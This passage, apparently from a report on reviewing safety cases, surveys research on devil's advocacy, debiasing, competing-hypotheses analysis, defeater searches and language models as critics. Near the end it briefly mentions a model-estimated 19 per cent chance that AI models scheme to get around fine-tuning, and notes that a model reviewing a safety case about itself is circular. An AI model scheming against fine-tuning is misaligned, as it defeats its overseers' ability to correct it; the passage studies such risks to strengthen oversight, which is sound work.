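Neither method is consistently better, so an evaluation team can choose based on what it has to decide. If it only has to decide whether the safety case justifies its claim, a critique is enough and saves the time needed to write a rival plan. Dialectical inquiry makes more sense when there is a real alternative, such as releasing the system to fewer users or adding an extra safeguard.

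### Evidence against the role

Nemeth had publicly doubted the devil's advocate for years before she tested the idea in 1998. In her first experiment, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". All the participants favoured less than $150,000.

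The other members' messages were pre-programmed. Two members agreed with the participant, and a third, B, either agreed too or argued for a much larger sum. When B dissented, B appeared sincere in some groups, while in others the experimenter appeared to have asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concluded that the devil's advocate had the opposite of the intended effect, and that people were convincing themselves they had been right all along.

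She compares those one-sided thoughts with thoughts under authentic dissent. Showing that the role makes people more one-sided than they would otherwise be requires a comparison with groups in which everyone agreed. There was also no correct sum, so participants with balanced thoughts did not necessarily reach better decisions than those without them.

The second experiment tested whether the advocate's own opinion mattered. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same objections in every version. The accomplice was either an authentic dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate:

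- one whose real opinion nobody knew
- one who was known to agree with the majority
- one who was known to believe the objections

Participants then suggested as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the authentic dissenter suggested more solutions, and more creative ones. The number and quality of solutions did not differ significantly among the three kinds of devil's advocate.

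The third kind of advocate is the most interesting because she differed from the authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part. She believed the objections, everyone knew it, and she used the same words. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot hope to change her mind, and because playing a part takes no courage. If Nemeth is right, a manager who finds a real sceptic and then introduces them as "our devil's advocate" may lose most of the benefit.

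One experiment whose designer expected the result is limited evidence for that conclusion. Nemeth's long-standing doubts are a form of researcher allegiance, like that of therapists who test their own treatments. They don't show that she was wrong, but they make evidence from other research teams more valuable. Suggesting solutions also differs from looking for flaws, so a participant who thought of five remedies for a management problem would not necessarily have noticed a gap in a hazard log.

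### Evidence from groups that really disagreed

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) used real dissenters instead of accomplices in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations and asked each which option they preferred. They then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

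The study measured how much more groups sought information supporting their favourite option than information against it. Real disagreement prevented this one-sided search more effectively than devil's advocacy did. Confidence partly explained the difference, since people who are less sure of their choice have more reason to look for evidence against it.

This experiment is the closest of these to the problem with safety cases because it measured confirmation bias directly, used working adults, and examined how people search for evidence rather than how they word a conclusion. Its 201 participants formed only 67 groups, or about 17 for each combination if divided evenly, so it could detect large differences more reliably than small ones.

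Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, then tested whether real disagreement leads groups to the right answer. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, which made C look worse than the rest. The researchers first asked each student for an individual choice, then used those choices to form the groups.

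| Group | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped mainly because people talked more. Groups that disagreed discussed the candidates for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. One group that agreed mentioned no facts. Its members found that they all preferred the same candidate and chose that one.

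The middle result is the most striking, because these groups found an answer that none of their members had favoured, but it is also the least certain. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported a p-value of .044 for the difference between 7 and 26 per cent, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives about .07 for the same counts. Earlier experiments had found little or no effect. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups given conflicting information did no better than the others. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, 5 per cent of groups with a single dissenter found the answer, compared with none of the groups that agreed.

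Having a dissenter who was right made a much larger difference, raising the success rate from 26 to 62 per cent (p = .001). These dissenters had no more information than anyone else and could not prove their case at the start. They may have been better judges, though, since the researchers could not assign anyone to prefer the right candidate. Everyone also knew that a correct answer existed and that some members had facts the others lacked. A safety team does not know whether there is a flaw to find, so it may stop looking sooner.

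Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups of three that repeatedly divided money between two options. People in this position often keep putting money into a losing option, much as an engineer might keep repairing a favourite safety method after it has failed. Groups were less prone to this when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Spending less on a losing option isn't always right, because a setback can be temporary, and Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the behaviour was rational.

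### How the results fit together

| Experiment | Devil's advocacy compared with | Outcome | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Consensus | Quality of decisions | Devil's advocacy |
| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Choosing the best option | Devil's advocacy |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Authentic dissent | Number and quality of solutions | Authentic dissent |
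| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey | Real disagreement | One-sided search for information | Real disagreement |

The results seem to contradict each other mostly because the studies compared assigned advocates with different alternatives. All four results are compatible with an assigned advocate being better than no opposition and worse than a real opponent. The studies also measured different outcomes, so managers can have written better plans in one study while volunteers thought of fewer solutions in another.

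Nemeth's stronger claim, that the role makes people defend their first opinion, is harder to reconcile with the other results. Her explanation is that listeners discount an objection when they know that someone assigned it. This is partly reasonable. Suppose a competent colleague sincerely objects to 60 per cent of unsafe systems and 20 per cent of safe ones. If someone is 90 per cent confident that a system is safe, learning that this colleague objects should lower their confidence to 75 per cent, even before they hear the reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every system, so the objection itself is no evidence that a system is unsafe, and listeners have only the advocate's findings to go on.

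But that can't explain the case of the advocate who was known to believe her objections, because her listeners had as much reason to take them seriously as the authentic dissenter's listeners did. The label also doesn't always make criticism ineffective, since the students and managers in Schweiger's experiments knew that the critics were following instructions and still made better decisions.

A likelier explanation is that only one of the procedures required the group to respond to the criticism. In the 1986 procedure, half the group wrote a critique and the other half had to revise its work until the critics accepted the assumptions. Nemeth's participants read a stranger's typed objections and were free to ignore them. A real opponent is hard to ignore because the group must persuade or outvote them, and a formal duty to respond may make an assigned critic harder to ignore too. This is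 an inference from experiments that differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the critic's words constant and vary only whether the group had to answer them.

Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, sampled the research on 12 techniques used by intelligence analysts and rated the evidence for devil's advocacy as moderate to strong. That supports assigning a devil's advocate when the alternative is unopposed agreement, but it does not show that the role is as good as a real dissenter. The experiments also lacked the personal stakes present in most safety reviews. Participants had opinions about an invented company or pilot, but no job, fee or favourite method depended on their verdict. People with a stake may resist both assigned and real critics more strongly.

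### When to recruit a real sceptic

A team can easily find out whether it already has a sceptic by having each reviewer privately write down, before the first meeting, a verdict, a probability that the top claim is true, and the weakest step in the argument. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues collected individual preferences in the same way. Doing this early matters because people may keep quiet once they hear that everyone else is satisfied. In an interview by Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that in real juries the majority on the first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 per cent of the time.

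If the private answers all agree, the team should look for a sceptic elsewhere when a wrong approval would be serious and there is still time to act on an objection. A team often won't include a dissenter by chance. When Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested their materials on individuals, only 11 per cent preferred the right candidate. At that rate, a random team of three would include such a person about 30 per cent of the time, and a team of six about half the time.

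The best dissenters to recruit are people who have different information, not just a different temperament. For the Nimrod, these would have been the crews who used the hot duct in flight and the mechanics who dealt with leaking fuel couplings. For an AI system, they might be staff who handle user complaints, or a researcher whose own tests gave worse results. Nemeth similarly argues that demographic variety, though valuable for other reasons, improves a decision only if it brings a variety of views.

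A sceptic can have a stake too. An engineer who has built a rival safety method gains if the favoured one fails, and may read the evidence with the opposite bias. The team should still hear the engineer's objections, since it can check each one, but give less weight to the engineer's overall verdict. In the pilot experiment, even dissenters who were wrong seemed to help a little by making the group talk for longer.

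Once the team has found a sceptic, it should invite them as a reviewer with full access to the evidence, let them give their own views, and avoid calling them a devil's advocate. Nemeth's second experiment is weak support for this advice, but following it takes no extra effort.

### When to assign the role

Assigning a devil's advocate is useful when the team can't find anyone who disagrees. It also suits an early draft, when there may be no settled conclusion for a sceptic to oppose and the authors can still change the design. It may also help when junior members are afraid to contradict a senior one, because a junior member given the role can say that criticism is their job. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, gave the role to a language model for a similar reason, in groups where some members had more power than others.

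The version that worked in Schweiger's experiments is more demanding than asking someone at the end of a meeting whether they can think of any problems. A rough equivalent for a safety case would start with the authors listing the assumptions behind the top claim. Two or more reviewers would then write a critique naming the particular steps they doubt. The authors would have to answer each point in writing by changing the claim, adding evidence or explaining why the doubt fails, and the critics would then say whether they accept the answer. All this should happen before the team announces a verdict, while changing course is still easy.

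Choosing the critics needs some care. In the experiment by Stone and colleagues, devil's advocacy groups whose members tended to think in less complex ways produced worse recommendations than the other groups, and their members took part less equally. *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?* (McIntyre, Hales and Moon, 2026) presents a 26-item questionnaire that measures people's inclination to take up the role, validated in four studies with 1,481 participants. A high score would identify a willing critic, but not necessarily one with the ability or technical knowledge to assess, for example, a fuel system.

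Advice on playing devil's advocate often assumes that the group wants new ideas. For example, Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* recommends asking questions and helping the team find new options rather than listing every reason an idea can't work. Questions are good for reducing personal friction, but a safety critic's job is to find reasons why a system might not be safe, and the critic shouldn't have to supply a solution before reporting a problem.

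If the team has only one real sceptic, it can use both methods. The sceptic argues in their own name, and a colleague who supports the safety case takes on the formal task of criticising it. This would follow the pattern in Greitemeyer's experiment, and the sceptic would not be the only person responsible for raising problems.

### Whether to rotate the role

Corporate Board Member's *Should Boards Use The 'Devil's Advocate' Strategy?* quotes Paul DeNicola of the accounting firm PwC, who advises boards not to give the role to the same person every time. This is professional advice with no experiment behind it, but there are reasons to follow it. Colleagues learn to predict a permanent critic's objections and may start to discount them. The critic may also become unpopular, or soften objections to avoid that. A critic whose own work will be reviewed next month has a reason to be fair, although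 colleagues who expect to review each other may go easy for the same reason.

Criticism is a skill, and rotating the role gives each person less practice at it. The managers in the 1989 experiment improved with practice, but they practised as whole groups, including groups that used consensus. The result supports using the procedure regularly, but it does not show that one person should keep the role. A sensible compromise is to rotate the role among a small group of trained people and change critics only between safety cases, so that whoever raises an objection stays long enough to judge the answer.

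### How to notice a ritual

Organisations can require criticism without getting much of it. A 2004 American law required intelligence analysts to use structured techniques, which include devil's advocacy, but one in three of the 80 analysts in Coulthart's survey said they never used them. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that the agencies were using the techniques more but did not systematically evaluate whether they worked. In its pilot study, reports that used the techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes. A wider range may make a report more useful, but analysts can also widen it just by adding paragraphs.

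The amount of work put into a critique is one clue to whether it is serious. Nemeth contrasts a ten-minute chat with the practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital, where staff who have decided to buy a stock spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. She considers this about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter. A critique that took an hour, mentions no particular step in the argument and could apply to any system is probably a formality.

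The changes a team makes after each session are a better clue. It can record whether it added a hazard, ran a new test, narrowed a claim or withdrew one. If the only changes are softer adjectives and an extra paragraph on limitations, the role has improved only the wording. One session without any changes proves little, since some safety cases are sound. But if a competent critic would prompt a substantial change in three cases out of ten, ten cases in a row with none would happen by chance less than 3 per cent of the time.

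Each reviewer can also track their confidence by writing down their probability again after the session and comparing it with the first one. If it has risen, they should be able to point to an objection they investigated and answered. If everyone feels surer but nobody has checked anything, the team may be using the critic as a prompt to rehearse its own side, as Nemeth's participants did.

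## Giving critics a method for building the opposing case

A critic who is asked to oppose a safety case but given no method will probably raise whatever comes to mind first and stop once its authors have an answer. Psychologists have tested some simple methods in experiments. The more elaborate ones come from safety engineering and are supported mainly by reasoning and engineers' accounts of using them.

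### Considering the opposite

The simplest method is for reviewers to ask whether they would judge evidence the same way if it had pointed in the other direction. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this in two experiments. In one, people assessed new evidence on social issues, and in the other they tested an impression of someone's personality. The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

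Asking people to be fair probably does little because most already think they are. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them a specific task. A reviewer who reads that a pump passed its leak test can list the faults they would have suspected in the test if the pump had failed, such as a badly calibrated gauge or an unrepresentative batch, and then check for them.

The method has also worked with experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number already suggested. Experts who listed arguments against the suggested number were less influenced by it. A reviewer could likewise list arguments against a failure rate proposed by a developer.

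In a later experiment, however, considering the opposite did not significantly reduce biased assimilation, and there was little evidence that it made people less selective about the information they chose to read. The experiment was published in 2023 and preregistered, meaning the researchers had fixed their plan in advance. Considering the opposite takes a few minutes and is worth doing, but a team shouldn't rely on it alone.

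Training critics beforehand may help a little. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a 40-minute session to 71 analysts who assess national risks for one European country and to 118 master's students. The session included an exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups showed less confirmation bias on a test afterwards. But everyone received the training, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice.

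Randomised trials avoid that problem. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues combined trials of debiasing lessons in education and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average trained student would do better than about 60 per cent of untrained students. Neither result shows that a trained reviewer finds more flaws in a safety case.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the authors'

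Reviewers usually see the evidence as part of the authors' argument, so they learn what a test is supposed to prove before they look at its results. Forensic scientists have a similar problem. Fingerprint examiners, for example, often know whom the police suspect.

In 2006 Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings. Each pair was actually one that the same expert had judged to be a match about five years earlier. Only one expert still called their pair a match, while three called theirs a definite mismatch and one could not decide. Five people is a tiny sample, and experts sometimes change their minds without prompting.

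Dror and the geneticist Greg Hampikian later gave 17 DNA analysts the evidence from a real rape case without any details of the case. The original analysts knew that another man had accused the suspect, and had concluded that they could not exclude the suspect. Only one of the 17 agreed, while 12 excluded him and four found the evidence inconclusive. Differences between laboratories may explain part of the disagreement.

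Some forensic laboratories now control the order in which examiners receive information. An examiner analyses the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. They can change their notes later, but the change stays on record. Dror's experiments support keeping irrelevant information away from examiners, but they are only indirect evidence for this procedure because they did not compare it with another order.

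For a safety case, the order might be:

1. The reviewer reads the top claim and a description of the system, then writes down the hazards they expect and the evidence they would want.
2. They read the test methods and judge them before seeing the results.
3. They read the results and write down what these show, with a probability that the top claim is true.
4. They read the authors' argument and record each change of mind, with a reason.

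The second step matters most, because reviewers tend to rate a method more highly when they like its result. *Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias* (2017) argues for a stricter version, in which researchers disguise the results until they have chosen and checked their methods. For example, a safety team could swap the labels of the old and new designs until it had decided which test runs to exclude.

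Reviewers who record an early judgement may become attached to it, like the people who guessed too early at a blurred picture. They should therefore record provisional probabilities and reasons, and nobody should treat a later change as evidence of a mistake.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A reviewer who considers the opposite may still compare the safety claim with only one vague alternative. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a technique from American intelligence work, makes the alternatives explicit. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

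For the Nimrod, one hypothesis might have been that fuel could not reach a hot duct, and another that it could but rarely did. Thirty years of successful flying fits both, so it does little to show which is right. Reports of fuel escaping during refuelling and re-entering the aircraft fit only the second. Comparing the evidence with both hypotheses makes it harder to count the thirty years as strong support for the first.

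The analyst then removes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, adds up only the negative ratings, and prefers the hypothesis with the fewest points against it. Finally, they check whether the conclusion depends on a few doubtful pieces of evidence and list future observations that could change it.

The weak point of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is that it counts only the negative ratings. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, give an example with five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH favours B because its negative ratings total one point, compared with two for A. Suppose that each positive point doubles a hypothesis's odds and each negative point halves them, that the pieces of evidence are independent, and that the hypotheses start out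 equally likely. A has a net score of 6 and B has 0, so A is 2⁶, or 64, times as likely as B.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports one of the first experiments on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. A journal published the study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. Twenty-four employees of a research company investigated the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. They read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among three possible causes after each round. Half used ACH, while the others rated the evidence only at the end.

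People gave more weight to new evidence when it supported the cause they already favoured. The correlation between their confidence in a cause and their rating of the next round of evidence for it was 0.28 with Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and 0.36 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the difference was much larger (0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without). But these groups had only seven and five people, and the significance test counted each person nine times, once for each cause in each of three rounds. Among experienced analysts, ACH made no detectable difference. Nobody knows for certain what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not measure whether ACH led to better answers.

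The experiment also helps answer whether people misread unwelcome evidence or merely give it too little weight, which the Rabin–Schrag model leaves open. Participants rated evidence in the opposite direction from the researchers in only 14 of 984 cases, so underweighting was far more common. Delaying the ratings did not seem to change them much, which suggests that people settle on the meaning of evidence when they first read it. This is another reason for reviewers to see the evidence before they read the authors' interpretation.

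Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or to work in their own way. The task, which had a correct answer, was to decide which of four invented tribes a man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in it. Bayes' rule gives the most likely tribe a probability of 46 per cent if the characteristics are treated as independent.

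| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each characteristic separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

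The smaller totals in the right-hand column cover the analysts whose written work allowed the researchers to judge.

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts think more about which evidence was useful, but it didn't make them more likely to choose the right tribe. Most also ignored its rule to judge each hypothesis only by the evidence against it. After half a day of training, only five of the 25 followed the rule, while 19 used evidence on both sides. This was reasonable, since the rule discards information.

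Mandel and colleagues analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave and found an average error of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .14). In both groups, the probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100 per cent, averaging 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without.

These analysts had no reason to prefer any of the tribes, so the experiment tests ACH as a way of reasoning and provides less evidence about whether ACH restrains someone who wants a particular answer. In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias and found no reduction. Coulthart had concluded in a 2017 review that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base, but Mandel and colleagues called that conclusion unwarranted.

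Simple arithmetic worked better. When Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100 per cent, the average error fell by 35 per cent. Averaging the adjusted probabilities across all 50 analysts increased the reduction to 61 per cent, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated answers, by pulling extreme numbers towards the middle, but it improved the ranking of the tribes only when the answers came from real analysts. A review team can adjust and average the probabilities its members recorded separately in the same way.

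A safety reviewer can reasonably keep the table of rival hypotheses but replace the scoring with likelihood ratios, estimating how probable each important result was under each hypothesis. They should also group results that share a cause, because five tests on the same faulty rig are not five separate pieces of evidence.

### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

An analyst using ACH compares hypotheses neutrally, whereas Leveson proposes that the safety engineer try to show that the system is unsafe. The engineer starts from an accident, such as a patient receiving too much insulin, and works backwards through everything that could cause it. If a thorough search finds no credible way for the accident to happen, that is evidence that the system is safe.

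How much evidence it provides depends on the quality of the search. Suppose a team is 90 per cent sure that a system has no serious flaw, and its search would find such a flaw 60 per cent of the time if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a flaw remains is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4 per cent

The team should now be about 96 per cent sure. If the search had been half-hearted and likely to find only 5 per cent of flaws, the team would be 90.5 per cent sure, hardly more than before. Authors with a stake have little reason to search hard for flaws in their own work, so changing the instruction may not achieve much unless someone else carries it out.

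A critic who finds a problem can present it as a counter-case, a structured argument that uses its own evidence to argue that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Showing this is easier than showing that the system is dangerous. METR took this approach with Anthropic's report on automated research, rejecting much of the argument but agreeing that the risk was very low.

A counter-case against the Nimrod's fire assessment could have had the top claim "The safety case does not show that the fire risk from the duct is tolerable". It could have supported this claim with evidence that crews used the duct throughout flight, that its insulation had gaps, and that fuel couplings leaked regularly. However, a critic in 2004 would have had to pick these three facts out from many others, which is harder than choosing them after the accident.

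A counter-case, which presents the objections as one argument, makes authors address how the problems combine. With a list of comments, they can answer one item at a time, calling each leak minor and each gap in the insulation small, without considering what happens when leaking fuel meets exposed hot metal.

### Searching for defeaters

Writing a whole counter-case takes time, and many doubts concern only one step of the argument. In a defeater search, the critic goes through the claims, evidence and assumptions one at a time and asks what would make each false or irrelevant. Hawkins lists five ways to respond to a doubt: show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, explain why the item in doubt deserves confidence, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or monitor for the problem while the system is in use.

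Two of Hawkins's doubts about the infusion pump illustrate the method. The original claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use.

The first doubt is that pumps leaving the factory may differ from the design document, in which case all the evidence could be about a slightly different pump. Hawkins would answer by showing that qualified engineers wrote the document, that others reviewed it and that the company controls new versions. A critic should ask for more direct evidence, because a carefully written document can still be out of date. Suppose the maker takes 60 pumps at random from the production line and all of them match. If one pump in 20 were different, a sample of 60 would miss the problem less than 5 per cent of the time. This defeater fails, and the test becomes new evidence in the safety case.

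The second doubt is that patients may not follow the user's guide. Hawkins answers it with training records and audits, some of which cannot exist until people are using the pump. Suppose the maker runs a trial with 120 patients, and 18 of them take a mealtime dose and then delay the meal. Their blood sugar could fall dangerously low, so this defeater would stand.

The authors could rescue the claim by changing it to "safe for patients who follow the guide". That might make it true, but just as many patients would be in danger. Instead, suppose they change the pump so that it asks whether food is ready before giving a mealtime dose. In a new trial, only three of 120 patients make the mistake. If the makers can show that they could not reasonably reduce the risk further, the revised claim might be:

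"Pumps from this production line, with the mealtime check, are adequately safe for trained patients, as long as regular audits find that no more than 3 per cent delay their meals."

The audits are needed because three mistakes among 120 patients would not be surprising even if the true rate were as high as 7 per cent. The revised claim is narrower than the original, but it is supported by a changed pump and two new sets of evidence.

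John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein set out eliminative argumentation at Carnegie Mellon University in 2015. The author lists reasons why a claim in the safety case might be false, and confidence in the whole case grows as evidence eliminates these doubts. A simple count of eliminated doubts can mislead, though, because an author can raise it by listing doubts that are easy to answer.

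*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. The calculation about searching suggests that refuting a new doubt only restores the confidence lost when the doubt was raised. Confidence should rise further only if the search was thorough enough that it would probably have found a real flaw.

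Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. If investigators can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the safety case's top-level claim. Authors can accept small remaining doubts if they justify doing so. These rules make it harder to answer a serious objection with just a sentence about limitations.

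Small doubts about each part of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about the whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which every part had to be true. Assuming the parts were independent, they needed 99.3 per cent confidence in each to have 95 per cent confidence in the whole fragment. With 95 per cent confidence in each part, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70 per cent.

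No team can investigate every doubt equally. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking these doubts, called defeaters, by how likely they are to stand, how much they would damage the argument and confidence in the top claim, and how much work they would take to resolve. The team that wrote the safety case shouldn't do this ranking alone, because someone with a stake in the approach could put the most threatening doubt last by calling it unlikely.

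Recording the search lets later readers check it. Hobbs complained that Goal Structuring Notation had few ways to express doubt, but the current version lets authors attach challenges to any part of the diagram and mark those they have defeated. Hawkins recommends keeping defeated challenges in a separate view so that they don't obscure the main argument.

### The order of the search

Whereas Hawkins makes authors their own first challengers, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to make the strongest argument they can for safety, while opponents look for its weaknesses. They compare this to a court, where the opposing biases of the two lawyers largely cancel out. Their practical procedure still begins with the authors:

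1. The developer forms a team with varied expertise, such as security specialists, safety engineers and AI researchers.
2. The team regularly attacks its own argument. It might use a checklist, or imagine that the safety case has already failed and ask why.
3. Colleagues who did not work on the safety case search it for further defeaters.
4. Third parties, such as government agencies, evaluation organisations or independent researchers, search it again.

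The authors revise the case after each search. This lets the team remove obvious mistakes with little effort before outsiders see the case, so the outsiders can spend their time on harder ones. Outside reviewers have examined a safety case from Google DeepMind, for example.

The comparison with a court is only partly convincing. Opposing biases cancel out only if they are about equally strong and both sides have similar access to evidence. A developer knows far more about its system than an outsider does, and a colleague from another team still works for the developer. In court, a neutral judge or jury decides, whereas a developer often decides for itself whether a critic's objection is good enough.

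The evidence for the staged search comes from practitioners. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved thought the reviewers succeeded partly because they were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe. This is only one success, and the reviewers may just have had different expertise.

A staged search can also go wrong if each group begins by reading the previous group's list, which saves time but directs everyone towards the same parts of the argument. Outsiders should write their own list first, then compare it with the earlier ones. They should also start before the design is final, because a flaw found at the last stage is the most expensive to fix and the easiest to explain away.

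### Language models as critics

A language model can produce a list of possible defeaters in seconds, and Barrett and colleagues list this as one aid to the team's own search. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested the idea on the safety arguments for two systems. The models found defeaters that experts already knew about, as well as plausible new ones. *SmartGSN* (2024) lists two other research groups that used language models for the same purpose.

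Models have improved a lot since 2024, so they can probably find more now. But a list of successes does not show whether a model is a good critic. A team also needs to know its hit rate, the share of real flaws it finds, and how many of its objections are false alarms. Suppose a model reviews a safety case with ten real flaws, raising 100 objections and finding eight of the flaws, while a human reviewer raises ten objections and finds five. The model has the better hit rate, but the authors have to investigate 92 false alarms to benefit from it.

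That trade-off may be worthwhile for a nuclear plant but not for a minor software update. Besides taking time, false alarms can do harm because authors who have dismissed 50 bad objections may dismiss the next one without reading it carefully. Hawkins advises critics to concentrate on challenges that could threaten the case, which applies especially to a model that can produce objections with almost no effort. The team could require the model to identify the particular step it disputes and a test that would settle the matter, then have a person discard the weak objections.

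Barrett and colleagues also used language models to estimate how likely each defeater was to be true. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. In their version, the model played all the experts. It estimated a 66 per cent chance that evaluators under pressure would bias their choice of tasks, and a 19 per cent chance that AI models would scheme to get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates for each defeater typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

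Such consistency makes the estimates reproducible but not necessarily accurate, since a model can repeat the same mistake ten times. When the researchers checked their method against real outcomes on a selected set of forecasting questions, its probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than those on the forecasting site Metaculus did. But a forecasting question has a clear answer on a fixed date, and it is much harder to say what would prove that "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" had a probability of 66 per cent.

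Language models can also play devil's advocate. Lee and colleagues used one this way in group discussions. However, a model's verdict depends heavily on the role it is given. In a test with four language models and three datasets, researchers asked AI analysts with different personas to judge whether the data supported a hypothesis. The most sceptical persona and the one most inclined to seek confirmation differed by 34 to 66 percentage points in how often they found support, even among analyses that had passed a quality check. A developer could therefore get a harsh or gentle review by changing a few words of the prompt. Because the overall verdict means little, the team should publish the prompt and judge each objection on its merits.

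A model that helped to write a safety case is unlikely to be an independent critic of it. Suppose the writer and the critic each miss 30 per cent of potential flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent of flaws will get past both. But if the critic misses 80 per cent of the flaws that the writer missed, 24 per cent will get past both, so the second check catches far fewer of the remaining flaws than the critic's 30 per cent miss rate suggests.

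Using a different company's model may not solve this. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were general test questions, so the figure for flaws in safety cases could be higher or lower.

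Starting the model in a new session without the earlier drafts should at least keep it from adopting the writer's framing. Even then, a model should not be the main critic of a safety case about itself. If the case has to establish that the model is trustworthy, relying on the model's review assumes part of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues warn against this kind of circular argument in their checklist.

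As with human critics, giving a model different information probably helps more than giving it a different personality. For example, a model could search thousands of incident reports from other infusion pumps for harms missing from the hazard log. A person could then check the original reports without having to trust the model's judgement about whether the pump was safe.

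## Choosing who appoints, pays and can overrule the critic

In many safety cases, the developer chooses the critic, pays for the work and decides what happens to the findings. A critic who writes a harsh review may then lose the next contract, or the developer may never publish the review or act on it.

### One neutral investigator or two opposed advocates

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for someone who wants evidence on both sides to hire two partisans instead of one neutral investigator. An employer usually can't see how hard an investigator searched, so has to reward results. If one person searches for both sides, finding evidence for one can cancel the reward for finding evidence for the other.

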